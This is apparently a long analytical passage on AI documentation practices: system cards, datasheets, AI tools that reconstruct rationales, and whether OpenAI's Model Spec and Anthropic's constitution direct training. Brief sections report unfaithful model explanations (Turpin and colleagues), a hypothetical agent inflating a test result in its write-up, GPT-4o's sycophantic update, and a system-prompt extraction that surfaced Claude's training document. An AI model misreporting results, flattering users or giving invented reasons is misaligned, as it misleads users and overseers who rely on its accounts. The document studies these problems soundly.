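Scores also depend heavily on what is on the list. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models by majority vote. xAI scored about 80%, near the top, but it tied for last on the index. The index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues' review of leading developers' documents covered the newer Grok 4.1, so better documentation may explain part of the gap. The weighting probably explains more. A third of the index's points are for data, computing power and other inputs, where xAI scored at most 3 out of 34. Mamirov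 and colleagues give 45% of their marks to critical risks and safety tests. Readers therefore need to know what was on the list to interpret a score such as "80% complete", and neither of these lists gives points for stating a reason for releasing the model.

### Reasons and results in recent system cards

System cards have far more room for reasons than two-page model cards do. Anthropic published at least three system cards between June and September 2026, and they include several kinds of statement.

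In the summary of its 24 July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties", meaning that tests found no new signs of it pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. That finding may well have been a reason for releasing the model, but the sentence doesn't connect it to a decision, so a reader can't tell whether a worse finding would have delayed the release.

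The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 does give a reason for a choice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* states that the company is releasing the model in two forms, with Fable 5 as the one for general use, because of "the powerful capabilities of this model". By Brandes's standard this reason is barely adequate, since powerful capabilities could equally justify releasing three forms, or none.

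When Anthropic made the same choice for the next version in September, it wrote that it did so "as with previous models in this class". It also explained that the general-use form has extra safeguards against certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Precedent is a poor justification, since the earlier choice might have been wrong, but it could easily be the actual reason, because a company that already has two sets of safeguards and two groups of customers may simply continue with the same arrangement.

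The June card gave a longer explanation for a new safeguard that limited the model's help with building advanced language models. A reader posted the passage on the discussion site Hacker News on the day of the release. As quoted there, Anthropic introduced the safeguard "in light of the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic also wrote that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing this rule through the safeguard would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break it.

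Anthropic gave two reasons for the safeguard: the pace of AI development and its rule against competing models, which also protects its business. Both may have influenced the decision, but the passage does not show whether Anthropic would have added the safeguard if it had no competitors, or if its models could not help build new ones. Giving these reasons is still much more informative than simply stating that the safeguard exists.

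Anthropic changed this safeguard almost immediately. In the version of the card quoted on 9 June, users would not be able to see when the safeguard was operating, unlike those for biology or cybersecurity. In a change log dated 11 June, Anthropic noted that the card had previously described the safeguard's initial version, and that the safeguard no longer differed in nature from the others. In the revised card, it hands the request to an Opus model instead.

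This log is useful because it records an alternative that the company tried and abandoned, which none of the three lists above would have required. A reader with only the revised text might assume that Anthropic had always planned to treat the safeguard like the rest. The log also records corrections of small mistakes, such as figures labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Companies don't plan to mislabel figures or replace a safeguard within two days, so entries like these are harder to explain as part of a prepared justification, though they are still the company's own account of what it changed.

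These passages all come from one developer, so they show what system cards can contain but not how often such cards give reasons. Measuring that would require going through many cards, listing the decisions each one mentions and counting how many come with a reason, a rejected alternative or a named decision-maker. The completeness studies have not done this, because they use lists of topics, not decisions.

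### Empty fields and full ones

An empty field means only that the developer did not publish a reason there. The developer may have had a good reason and kept it private, or may have published it somewhere else. All ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues read refer to further documentation, and Lang Oreamuno and colleagues note that developers sometimes document their models on other sites, such as GitHub. A fair search for a company's reasons therefore has to cover its blog posts, papers and policies as well as its cards.

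A completed section in a model card is weaker evidence of the developer's reasons than it looks, because the text may not have come from anyone who took part in the decision. Liang and colleagues found that 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact, about 85%, apparently came from automated tools that build a model and write part of its card. The emissions figures in those sections may be accurate, but their presence is not evidence that the developer considered emissions when choosing how to train the model.

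An experiment by the same researchers shows that a complete card isn't necessarily a faithful one. To test whether better cards attract more downloads, they picked 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for them. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long, and downloads rose moderately afterwards. On a completeness count, the 42 models went from almost undocumented to well documented, apparently without the people who had built them contributing anything.

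## When are these documents written, and does writing them change the design?

Interviews suggest that many teams write their documentation late, if they write it at all. Some researchers hope that documenting earlier would also produce better systems, because a team that has to explain a choice while it is still open may choose differently. Experiments show that forms and prompts can change what developers notice and write down, but there is much less evidence that they change what developers build.

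### Writing it down later

Developers often have little to gain from documentation. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners, most of them at AI platform companies or large technology firms. One described documentation as "a nice-to-have but always an afterthought", and a start-up founder called it a "luxury". Others said that developers saw no reason to write down what they already knew, and that documentation didn't help them get promoted. Chang and Custis recruited only people whose work involved documentation, so developers in general may be even less keen. Some interviewees found it worthwhile, including an engineer who said that going back over earlier work saved the team a lot of time.

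Even people who fill in a form may not think much about its questions. A datasheet is a form about a dataset, with questions about why its creators made it, how they collected the data and whether the people in it consented. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer a datasheet's questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. When participants couldn't answer a question, they typically didn't ask anyone for help. They cared more about whether a dataset was approved for use than about whether anyone should use it. Although the questions were largely meant to encourage people to build AI responsibly, participants didn't make that connection.

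Heger and colleagues caution that the exercise was not a test of datasheets, because they left out the usual guidance on when to answer each question and gave out all the questions at once in a Word document. These conditions make it a fair imitation of a team filling in a template at the end of a project.

In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 21 empirical studies for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. They report that practitioners often forget details they didn't record during development, and that reconstructing them later is slow and error-prone. Some practitioners save time by copying text from another system's documentation.

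Reasons are harder to recover than facts. In the filter example, anyone with access to the code can see in May that the threshold is 0.3, and can rerun the tests to count the missed requests. But the code does not record the team's discussion about retraining the filter. Winecoff and Bogen make the same point about reviews and procedures, which nobody can deduce from the finished system, so they recommend documenting the development process as it happens.

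The datasheet for BookCorpus shows what late documentation can and can't do. BookCorpus is a collection of about 11,000 self-published books that researchers released in 2015, and Google used it to help train its language model BERT. Bandy and Vincent, who had not created the collection, wrote a datasheet for it in 2021. They examined the books and where they came from, and found thousands of duplicates, a heavy skew towards some genres and signs that the collection violated the copyright restrictions on many of the books. But they couldn't learn from the books whether the creators knew about the duplicates or, if they did, why they kept them.

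Sometimes someone other than the developer writes the documentation later. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read documentation for 132 models and found at least four model cards that Hugging Face staff had written on behalf of the models' creators. Another 45 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its key points. Bhat and colleagues conclude that model documentation is "an afterthought at best", but they inferred this from the documents' contents, not from when people wrote them.

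In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems and found that at least 19% of organisations had added record-keeping to systems they had already deployed. The most common additions were performance metrics, which software can log from then on, but these logs don't recover what people said at earlier meetings.

This evidence shows that documentation is often written late more clearly than it shows how late. Interviewees describe their habits from memory, and most were not writing the long system cards that large developers publish today.

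### Cards that follow the release

The largest developers' documents have publication dates, and some came out after the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI decides what counts as a frontier model, so by this reasoning it also decides which models need a card.

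A card published late may contain a rationale written earlier. The publication date shows only the latest time someone could have written the text, and Google's staff may have drafted theirs before the release. A company could also write an entire card in the week of a release and publish it on release day. An outsider would need reliably dated drafts to tell these cases apart.

The delay matters more for people outside the company, because customers use the model without being able to read the developer's account of its risks until the card appears. Publishing the card on release day only partly solves this, because by then nobody outside can use it to argue against the release. The card's reasons can influence that decision only if people inside the company, or outside testers with early access, read and challenge them beforehand.

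### Does documenting earlier change the design?

Earlier documentation could improve a system if the form prompts a developer to notice a problem, the developer takes it seriously enough to write it down, and someone then changes the system. Researchers have mostly studied the first two steps. Of the 37 documentation methods that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, only eight came with empirical evidence to guide or evaluate them, and the evidence on whether documentation improves ethical decisions is mixed.

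Bhat and colleagues tested their own tool, DocML, which displays a model card beside the notebook where a data scientist writes and runs code. Users can see a short description of what belongs in each section, and DocML warns them about empty sections before they export the card. They can also link a section to the code it describes.

The researchers recruited 16 people who had built and shared models, and gave the tool to eight of them, chosen at random. Everyone received a notebook and an incomplete model card, and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the documentation for their choice. In the second, they built a new model from different features of the same data and updated the documentation to match.

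Three of the eight people in the DocML group added something about ethics, such as a note that the model used race and ethnicity. None of the eight people in the other group did. The sample is so small that this difference could be chance. If the same three people would have written about ethics with or without the tool, there was a 10% chance that all three would land in the DocML group (8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14). A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. Without that person, the result is two of seven against none of eight, which would happen by chance 20% of the time.

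DocML did not help people correct mistakes. The card they received contradicted the notebook in three places, so each group of eight could have made 24 corrections. The DocML group made nine and the other group made ten. The tool was more useful for keeping documents consistent. In the first task, six of the eight people with DocML kept their notebook notes in line with the card, compared with two of the eight without it.

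None of this shows whether DocML changed a design. Participants chose one model and built another, but Bhat and colleagues compared what people wrote and how they worked, not the models, so a participant could have noted that a model used race without removing it. They also acknowledge that they had just told everyone about model cards, so the experiment couldn't show how well DocML would prompt people who weren't already thinking about them.

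Boyd's 2021 experiment with datasheets came slightly closer to measuring action. As Winecoff and Bogen describe it, 23 practitioners received a dataset and a scenario for using it, and some also received a datasheet. Those with the datasheet were more likely to notice ethical issues without prompting, though many of the others recognised the problems once the researcher pressed them. Both groups found it difficult to work out what to do next. Boyd tested the effect of reading a finished datasheet, which may differ from the effect of writing one.

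Other research in the same review suggests why awareness changes some designs but not others. In one study, documenting data helped teams discuss gender as a social construct and decide together how to label it, although they might have reached this design decision without the documentation. In an ethnographic study of another organisation, practitioners who reflected on their data labels recognised that identity is complicated, but the organisation still sorted people into discrete racial categories. Its documentation practices depended largely on business demands, not on what the practitioners believed.

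The team in the filter example could easily have the same problem. An engineer who fills in a model card on 1 March may realise that six missed harmful requests in a hundred are too many, and that retraining the filter would be the best solution. But if only the chief executive can move the May release date, the engineer can't get the filter retrained alone. The card can change the design only if somebody with authority over the schedule reads it in time.

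People may also notice a problem and leave it out of the documentation. Winecoff and Bogen report that some practitioners feel unqualified to speculate about harms, while others worry that a written warning could cause legal trouble or bad publicity if outsiders saw it. A team might therefore discuss a danger and change its design because of it, but record neither the danger nor the reason for the change. Studies of documents alone would miss that improvement.

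The murder-case experiment still gives some support to early documentation, because knowing in advance that they would have to justify their verdict helped the students. But those students had no release date to meet and could change their own verdicts. A direct test would randomly assign development teams to write their documentation either during the project or at the end, then compare the systems they built.

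### How staff respond to record-keeping

In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 58 respondents said that keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes good. One respondent reported that colleagues became "more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". This suggests that record-keeping can change how people work, but it isn't evidence that they designed better systems.

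Of the 100 respondents, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some mentioned colleagues who struggled with the software, became less active at work or kept avoiding the task. One gave a more serious example, in which people changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets before "reverting them back after audits are done". Anyone who inspected the data only during the audit would have seen false information, even if the records had been accurate beforehand.

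Chappidi and colleagues also list ways people might appear to comply while undermining the records. People might alter the timing or contents of an entry, describe events in a flattering way, avoid activities that leave a record, delay entering information, or falsify it. The researchers suggested these as possibilities and did not count how often respondents had seen them. The survey includes one account of people altering data for an audit but does not estimate how common that is.

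The 23% figure is the share of respondents who knew of any resistance, not the share of employees who resisted or of records that were wrong. Chappidi and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform, and most had no more than five years' experience. The participants' organisations used algorithms for purposes such as hiring, purchasing and logistics. Resistance may be more or less common at large AI developers, but their staff also have targets and deadlines, so there is no obvious reason to expect none.

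### When AI supplies the reasons

Software can log an event automatically, but a person has usually had to supply the reason for it. For example, programmers write a short message when they save a change to shared code. AI tools can now infer missing reasons from other records, so producing a rationale takes much less effort, even years after a decision.

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) built one such tool, Argus, which they describe in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*. Their main example is a change to OkHttp, a program that handles internet connections. The programmer described the change only as "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN is a networking feature). Elsewhere in the project's records, developers had explained that using the feature on some Android phones could crash an app, and had discussed workarounds. Argus gathers such passages and uses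 a language model to summarise what a change was for, why the project needed it and which alternatives the developers considered but didn't use.

To test Argus, two annotators read the records of 50 code changes and marked the sentences that gave these kinds of information. Argus found 93% of the sentences they had marked, but only 51% of the sentences it selected matched their labels. For rejected alternatives, only 8 of its 52 selections matched. In one case it selected a workaround that was already in the app and had nothing to do with the problem.

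These errors carried over into the summaries. Argus described rejected alternatives for nine changes where the annotators had found none. This is a worrying mistake for a tool that explains decisions, because readers might believe that developers had carefully weighed options they never thought about.

Argus ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But even a perfect score would show only that Argus's answers matched the annotators', and the annotators worked from the same records and were not the original developers. It would not show that the recorded reasons were the real reasons for the changes. Sun and colleagues also showed the summaries to 12 programmers, who found them useful. These programmers were unfamiliar with the changes, so they couldn't say whether the explanations were true.

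Another approach is to ask the person who made the decision. In *ClearFairy*, Son, Choi and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for website and app designers. Designers talk through their decisions as they work, and the assistant flags explanations that seem weak or missing. It places a question beside the relevant part of the design and suggests an answer based on the designer's earlier decisions, which the designer can accept, revise or reject.

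In a study, 12 professional designers accepted about 61% of the suggested reasons unchanged, accepted another 24% after revising them, and rejected 15%. The assistant rated 83% of the decisions in these sessions as strongly explained, compared with 14% when designers talked through their work without it. The designers said the questions helped them explain choices that had felt too obvious to mention.

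Son and colleagues counted a suggested reason as correct if the designer accepted it. This is a weak test, because people can sincerely endorse reasons that played no part in their choice, as in the experiment with switched photographs. The designers had some advantages over those participants, since they were discussing recent work that was still in front of them and had an incentive to check their answers, which they knew would affect later suggestions. Even so, a plausible suggestion could easily replace a vague memory.

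The assistant's definition of a strong explanation makes this more likely. A strong explanation has to refer to the situation, prior knowledge or a comparison with alternatives, while one that gives only a personal preference counts as weak. Suppose a designer makes a button blue because she likes blue. If she says so, the assistant will ask for more and may suggest that blue improves readability. Her final explanation could then score better than her first while being less accurate.

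Both tools try to recover a person's reasons, but if AI wrote the code, there may be none to recover. Suppose the team asks an AI agent to tune its filter, the agent sets the threshold to 0.3, and an engineer approves the change because the tests pass. The engineer can explain the approval but doesn't know why the agent chose 0.3 over 0.35. If the engineer asks the agent a month later, it will generate a new explanation, which may have little to do with what produced the original choice.

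*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out an important influence on its answer, even when the model gives both together. The models were shown worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). This made them more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations failed to mention the pattern and often defended a wrong answer on other grounds. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings made a similar mistake. The models Turpin and colleagues tested were far less capable than today's, but a more capable model could also write a more convincing explanation of a choice it made for some other reason.

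Models can also misreport their results. Suppose an AI agent builds and tests a replacement filter that catches 95 of 100 harmful requests, but reports 99 in its write-up. If the company copied that figure into a system card, readers would get an inflated result even if everyone at the company was honest. An inflated result is easier to catch than an invented reason, because someone can compare it with the experimental data.

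Using AI to draft the documents would save time, and the practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study wanted as much automation as possible. But "Datasheets for Datasets" deliberately avoids automating the answers, because the questions are meant to make people think. If an AI agent fills in the filter's model card on 1 March, the card will be early and may be accurate, but the team may never have had to consider whether to postpone the release.

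## Do behaviour specifications direct training or describe its results?

A developer can write a behaviour specification and then train a model to follow it, or train the model and then write down how it behaves. If the specification came first, its rules, and perhaps the reasons for them, existed while they could still affect the model. If it came afterwards, a stated reason may only be a defence of whatever the training happened to produce. OpenAI openly does some of both with its Model Spec, whereas Anthropic describes its constitution as a text that shapes Claude.

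### How a text gets into a model

Suppose the company with the chatbot filter adopts a rule that the chatbot should admit when it isn't sure of an answer. Nobody can program this rule directly into a language model, so the company has to train the model to follow it. The company has four main ways to do this, which it can combine.

One way to use a written rule in training is to give it to human raters, who read pairs of answers and pick the one that better fits the rule. The company trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the chatbot until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot never receives the text of the rule, so the rule's influence depends on how carefully the raters apply it. OpenAI first planned to use its specification this way. In *Introducing the Model Spec*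 (2024), it offered the text as guidelines for researchers and raters, and said only that it would explore whether models could learn from the text directly.

Another way is to have an AI model read the rule and rank the answers in place of the raters. OpenAI has built a "Model Spec Ranker" that does this, and people who judged answers for themselves agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI used it to compare the Spec with public opinion. This shows that a model can rank answers by the text, but not that OpenAI trains its models on those rankings.

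The company can also give a model the rule, have it write conversations in which a chatbot admits uncertainty, and train its own chatbot to imitate them. Finally, it can teach the chatbot the text of the rule, so that the chatbot can recall it and reason about it.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) combines the last three. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It adds the relevant safety rules to each prompt in a large set, and the model reasons about the rules and answers. A reward model that can also read the rules filters out poor answers. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples. The reasoning in these examples still refers to the deleted rules, so the model has to learn the rules to imitate it. In a final reinforcement learning stage, the same reward model scores the model's new answers.

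This method requires someone to write the rules before anyone makes the examples, so the text must have come before the behaviour the model learned from it. But that text was OpenAI's internal safety policies, not the published Model Spec. The Spec is a related document, and its readers can't tell how closely it matches the policies the model learned.

Anthropic uses its constitution in similar ways. Claude uses the text to write training conversations, produce responses that fit the constitution and rank possible responses. Some of this data is meant to help Claude learn and understand the document. In 2024, OpenAI contrasted its own method with Anthropic's earlier one, in which a model learned from labels without seeing the principles behind them, but that contrast is now out of date.

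### What the two companies claim

When OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, it said the draft reflected documentation it already used, its research, and work in progress. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the same day that OpenAI had not yet implemented the Spec in its current form. The published text therefore had not directed the training of any model then on sale, although older guidelines behind parts of it may have.

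Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* found this order of events strange, arguing that a company should settle such a document before it sells the model. Its author guessed that the training team had long had something similar, and that OpenAI adjusted the goals when the product team asked for a modern version. OpenAI's own account supports the first guess, but the second is speculation.

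OpenAI gave a much fuller description in March 2026, saying that the Spec is in many ways descriptive but is also a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the models' behaviour at the time. Much of the writing is "translation", which means making existing work on behaviour, safety and policy simpler and more consistent. If training accidentally teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and removes it by changing either the model or the Spec.

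A descriptive text can describe an existing policy or the model's existing behaviour. A description of a policy may accurately report what directed the training, much as the draft system card based on the minutes accurately reported the choice of filter threshold. But a description of the model's behaviour is not evidence that anyone intended that behaviour. The Model Spec contains both kinds of description, and readers usually can't tell which kind a particular rule is.

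The 2025 Spec told models to keep most refusals to one sentence. If a new model started refusing in a friendly paragraph and users liked it, OpenAI could retrain the model, or it could rewrite the rule and add that longer refusals treat people with more respect. That might sincerely be why OpenAI kept the behaviour, but it wouldn't be why the behaviour arose. Anyone who read the new rule later would probably assume that OpenAI had set out to produce longer refusals.

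Changing the text is often sensible, because some rules are badly worded and others turn out to be mistaken once millions of people use the model. For its February 2025 revision, OpenAI drew on public feedback, alignment research and experience with deployed models. It also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Because OpenAI revises the Spec in public, outsiders can compare versions to see what changed, but they can't tell from the comparison whether a model had changed first. OpenAI's March 2026 post gives no figures for how often it changes the text instead of the model.

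In January 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim, writing that the content of the constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior". It also called the document the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, described the aim more modestly to Lawfare, as training nothing into the model that goes against the text. Anthropic could fail to achieve that aim, and it warns that Claude may not always live up to the document.

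*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) takes precedence over any instruction that conflicts with it, but it doesn't contain every reason for Claude's behaviour. It mentions separate, more specific guidelines that take account of things like commercial viability, legal constraints and the company's reputation. These guidelines are supposed to be consistent with the constitution, but many different guidelines could be. If a guideline on liability made Claude more cautious about some legal question, someone looking for the reason in the constitution would find only general principles compatible with that caution.

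Askell and colleagues report that several Claude models gave feedback on drafts of the constitution and in many cases supplied first-draft wording. Anthropic has trained Claude models on some form of constitution since 2023, so models that learned from earlier principles have helped to write later ones. Askell and colleagues also hope that Claude will one day read the latest version and recognise much of itself in it. Anthropic could achieve this by changing Claude, the text, or both. Changing both would be close to what OpenAI describes.

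The two companies' positions are largely compatible, because Anthropic's claim is mostly about how it uses its document and OpenAI's is mostly about how it writes its own. A company could do both by translating existing policy into a clear document and then training its next model on that document.

### A constitution that came out early

An unplanned event gives Anthropic's claim some support. In late November 2025, Richard Weiss was trying to extract the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot at the start of a conversation, from the newly released Claude Opus 4.5. The output included a section called "soul_overview". Models often invent such sections, so Weiss regenerated the text ten times. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, quotes Weiss's finding that the copies matched except for one dropped parenthetical. Reddit users obtained identical snippets,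 according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*.

Matching copies suggested that the model had memorised a real text, but they couldn't show where the text came from. Askell then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on that document, including in supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate examples. She added that the extracted versions were not always accurate but that most were "pretty faithful" to the original.

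This is good evidence that Anthropic had written a version of the document, and trained Opus 4.5 on it, before it released that model in November. It published the constitution about two months later, on 21 January 2026. Anthropic didn't choose when the earlier version came out, or which version it was, so this is better evidence than a company's announcement that it had a draft all along. It rests partly on Askell's word, but it would be hard to explain how a model could recite a long document that had played no part in its training.

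The evidence covers only part of the published constitution. The extracted text was about 14,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the published version at more than 35,000. The extraction can't show when Anthropic wrote the rest, or which model first learned from it. Some of the extracted text also changed before publication. Anthropic's stated mission, for example, went from developing AI that is "safe, beneficial, and understandable" to ensuring that the world gets safely through the transition to transformative AI.

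The date of a text also doesn't establish when the decisions it explains were made. Both versions explain why Anthropic is building AI despite considering it potentially very dangerous. They describe this as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Anthropic wrote this before it finished training Opus 4.5, but more than two years after it began training Claude models. The passage therefore came too late to be an ex ante justification for entering the business. It may still accurately reconstruct the founders' reasons, but the extraction doesn't help establish whether it does.

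The reasons in the constitution are there partly to train Claude, which is a further complication. Askell and colleagues explain their rules because they expect explained rules to generalise better. For example, they worry that if they taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when that isn't in the person's interest, Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

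This gives Anthropic a motive to choose reasons that have a good effect on Claude, which may not be the reasons that mattered most to the company. Claude may learn a liability rule better from "this protects vulnerable people" than from "this protects us from lawsuits", even if lawsuits were the company's first concern. The motive doesn't show that Anthropic has done this, and the document is fairly candid about money. It describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success, and acknowledges that a commercial incentive might affect which traits Anthropic brings out in the model and that competition and lack of time shape the company's work. These admissions make the document as a whole more credible, but they are too general to show which rules would be different without commercial pressure.

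### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A rule that a company has written in advance may not affect the decision it applies to. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model, which turned out to be much more sycophantic than the one it replaced. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A week later, the company described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the update came to be released.

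During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates a model's answers on several criteria, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe, whether they follow the Model Spec and whether users like them. The April update added a rating based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. The Spec therefore influenced training, but how much depended on its weight relative to the other criteria.

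OpenAI then tested the updated model. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Some of its researchers were, however, studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Experienced staff who knew the Spec well also tried the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

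The company had to decide whether to withhold the update because of its testers' unease, despite the favourable numbers. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

This is unusually good evidence of the reason OpenAI acted on, because the company identified both the alternative it rejected and the consideration that decided the matter, and neither made it look good. But the account is still OpenAI's own reconstruction, and "positive signals" is vague. OpenAI's user trials measure ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of usage, so the company may have launched because people rated the answers highly, because they used ChatGPT more, or both. The difference matters because OpenAI now commits in the Spec to optimising answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't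 benefit the user.

OpenAI resolved this mismatch by changing the model. It adjusted the system prompt late on the Sunday and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even if user trials went well. The rule against sycophancy may have influenced these decisions, because it gave OpenAI's staff and critics a written standard that the update had failed. But the rule had not prevented the launch, and it described ChatGPT's behaviour poorly in late April.

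### What adherence scores can show

If a specification directs training, the resulting models should mostly follow it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 16 models from six developers. Newer models have since replaced all 16. The researchers split three published texts into separate rules, had GPT-4.1 write test prompts, and selected 20 prompts for each rule, or 2,360 in all. For the main result, a model from each developer answered the prompts and then judged whether its own answers followed that developer's rules.

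| Developer | Text | Rules | Prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution, 2023 version | 49 | 980 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, 2025 version | 46 | 920 | 0.76 |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot | 23 | 460 | 0.64 |

These scores don't show which developer is best at following its own rules, because both the rules and the judges differ. Google's score is especially hard to interpret because it is unclear whether Sparrow's rules still apply to Google's models, as Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. The tested Gemini model's 64% score may measure how often it followed rules that had no part in its training.

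Some low scores also came from the judges. Under one OpenAI rule, models should try to prevent imminent harm but offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, the judges marked them as breaking the rule. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the rule's wording and to the judges applying it too literally.

Their most relevant finding, mentioned only in passing, is that Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did, despite doing badly on the rule about short refusals. Anthropic presumably didn't train Claude on a competitor's rules. Both companies want chatbots that are honest and useful and that refuse to help with serious crimes, so a model from either company will satisfy much of the other's specification. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that the developer's specification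 influenced the model.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the answer and a short note on what would count as compliance, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72% of the prompts, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The difference between the last two is about 12 prompts, which could easily be chance. GPT-5 Thinking may also have had an advantage because it scored its own answers.

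The rise from 72% to 89% could have occurred because OpenAI became better at training models to follow the Spec. It could also have occurred because OpenAI kept editing the Spec to match its newest models, since the older models would then be scored against a text that fit them less well. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained the older models account for some of the increase, though OpenAI considers the effect small. OpenAI could check by scoring each model against the Spec that was current when it trained that model. If the rise nearly disappeared, most of it would have come from the edits.

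A model may also follow a rule that no longer affects it. The Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering difficult questions that require calculation. OpenAI reports that its newer models naturally learn to do this through reinforcement learning. They would presumably pass a test of that rule even if OpenAI had deleted the rule before training them.

Chan argues that the public needs evidence that models adhere to their specifications, partly because a company might respond to criticism by changing its specification without changing the model. Adherence tests are good at detecting this. But he warns that pressure to publish good scores could lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. Their scores would then improve because the specification had been changed to fit the model's behaviour.

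### Testing a rule that changed

A rule that changes on a known date offers better evidence. Suppose the company's specification tells its chatbot to ask a question whenever a request is unclear. On 1 June, the company publishes a new rule telling the chatbot to give its best guess first and ask afterwards. Researchers put the same 500 unclear requests to the company's models from March, May and August, and count how many answers follow the new rule.

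| Result | March model | May model | August model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes after the text | 20% | 21% | 75% |
| Behaviour changes before the text | 20% | 74% | 76% |

The published rule may have caused the change in the first row, but it can't have caused the change in the second, because the May model was already behaving in the new way. The researchers should also test rules that stayed the same. If the August model improved just as much on those, it may be better at following instructions in general.

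The main weakness of this test is that outsiders know only the publication date. The company might have written the new rule in February, trained the May model on it and published it in June. The result would look like the second row, although the text had come first. This is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a document it hadn't yet published. The first row isn't conclusive either. A manager might have decided in June that the chatbot asked too many questions, and told one team to rewrite the rule and another to retrain the model. That decision would then have caused both the new text and the new behaviour, and neither would have caused the other.

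Researchers also need access to the old models. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its deployed models, except in extreme cases, so later comparisons should at least be possible for Claude.

The developer could run a much stronger test by taking two copies of the same partly trained model and finishing their training with the new rule for one and the old rule for the other. If everything else were the same, a clear difference in behaviour would show that the text had an effect. Anthropic says it uses the constitution to generate training data, so it could generate two sets of data from versions of the constitution that differ by a single passage.

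But even this experiment would show only that the rule affected the model. If the company removed the explanation and kept the rule, the results would show whether the explanation helped Claude to learn, but not whether it was why the company adopted the rule. That would require knowing what the people who approved the change were considering at the time.

### Public rules and internal ones

These tests use the published text, but a company's staff may work from a different one. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves out some of the company's internal policy distinctions. Meta is a more extreme case, because its detailed rules for chatbots became public only when Reuters obtained them.

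Reuters reported in August 2025 on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It was more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. One passage allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child.

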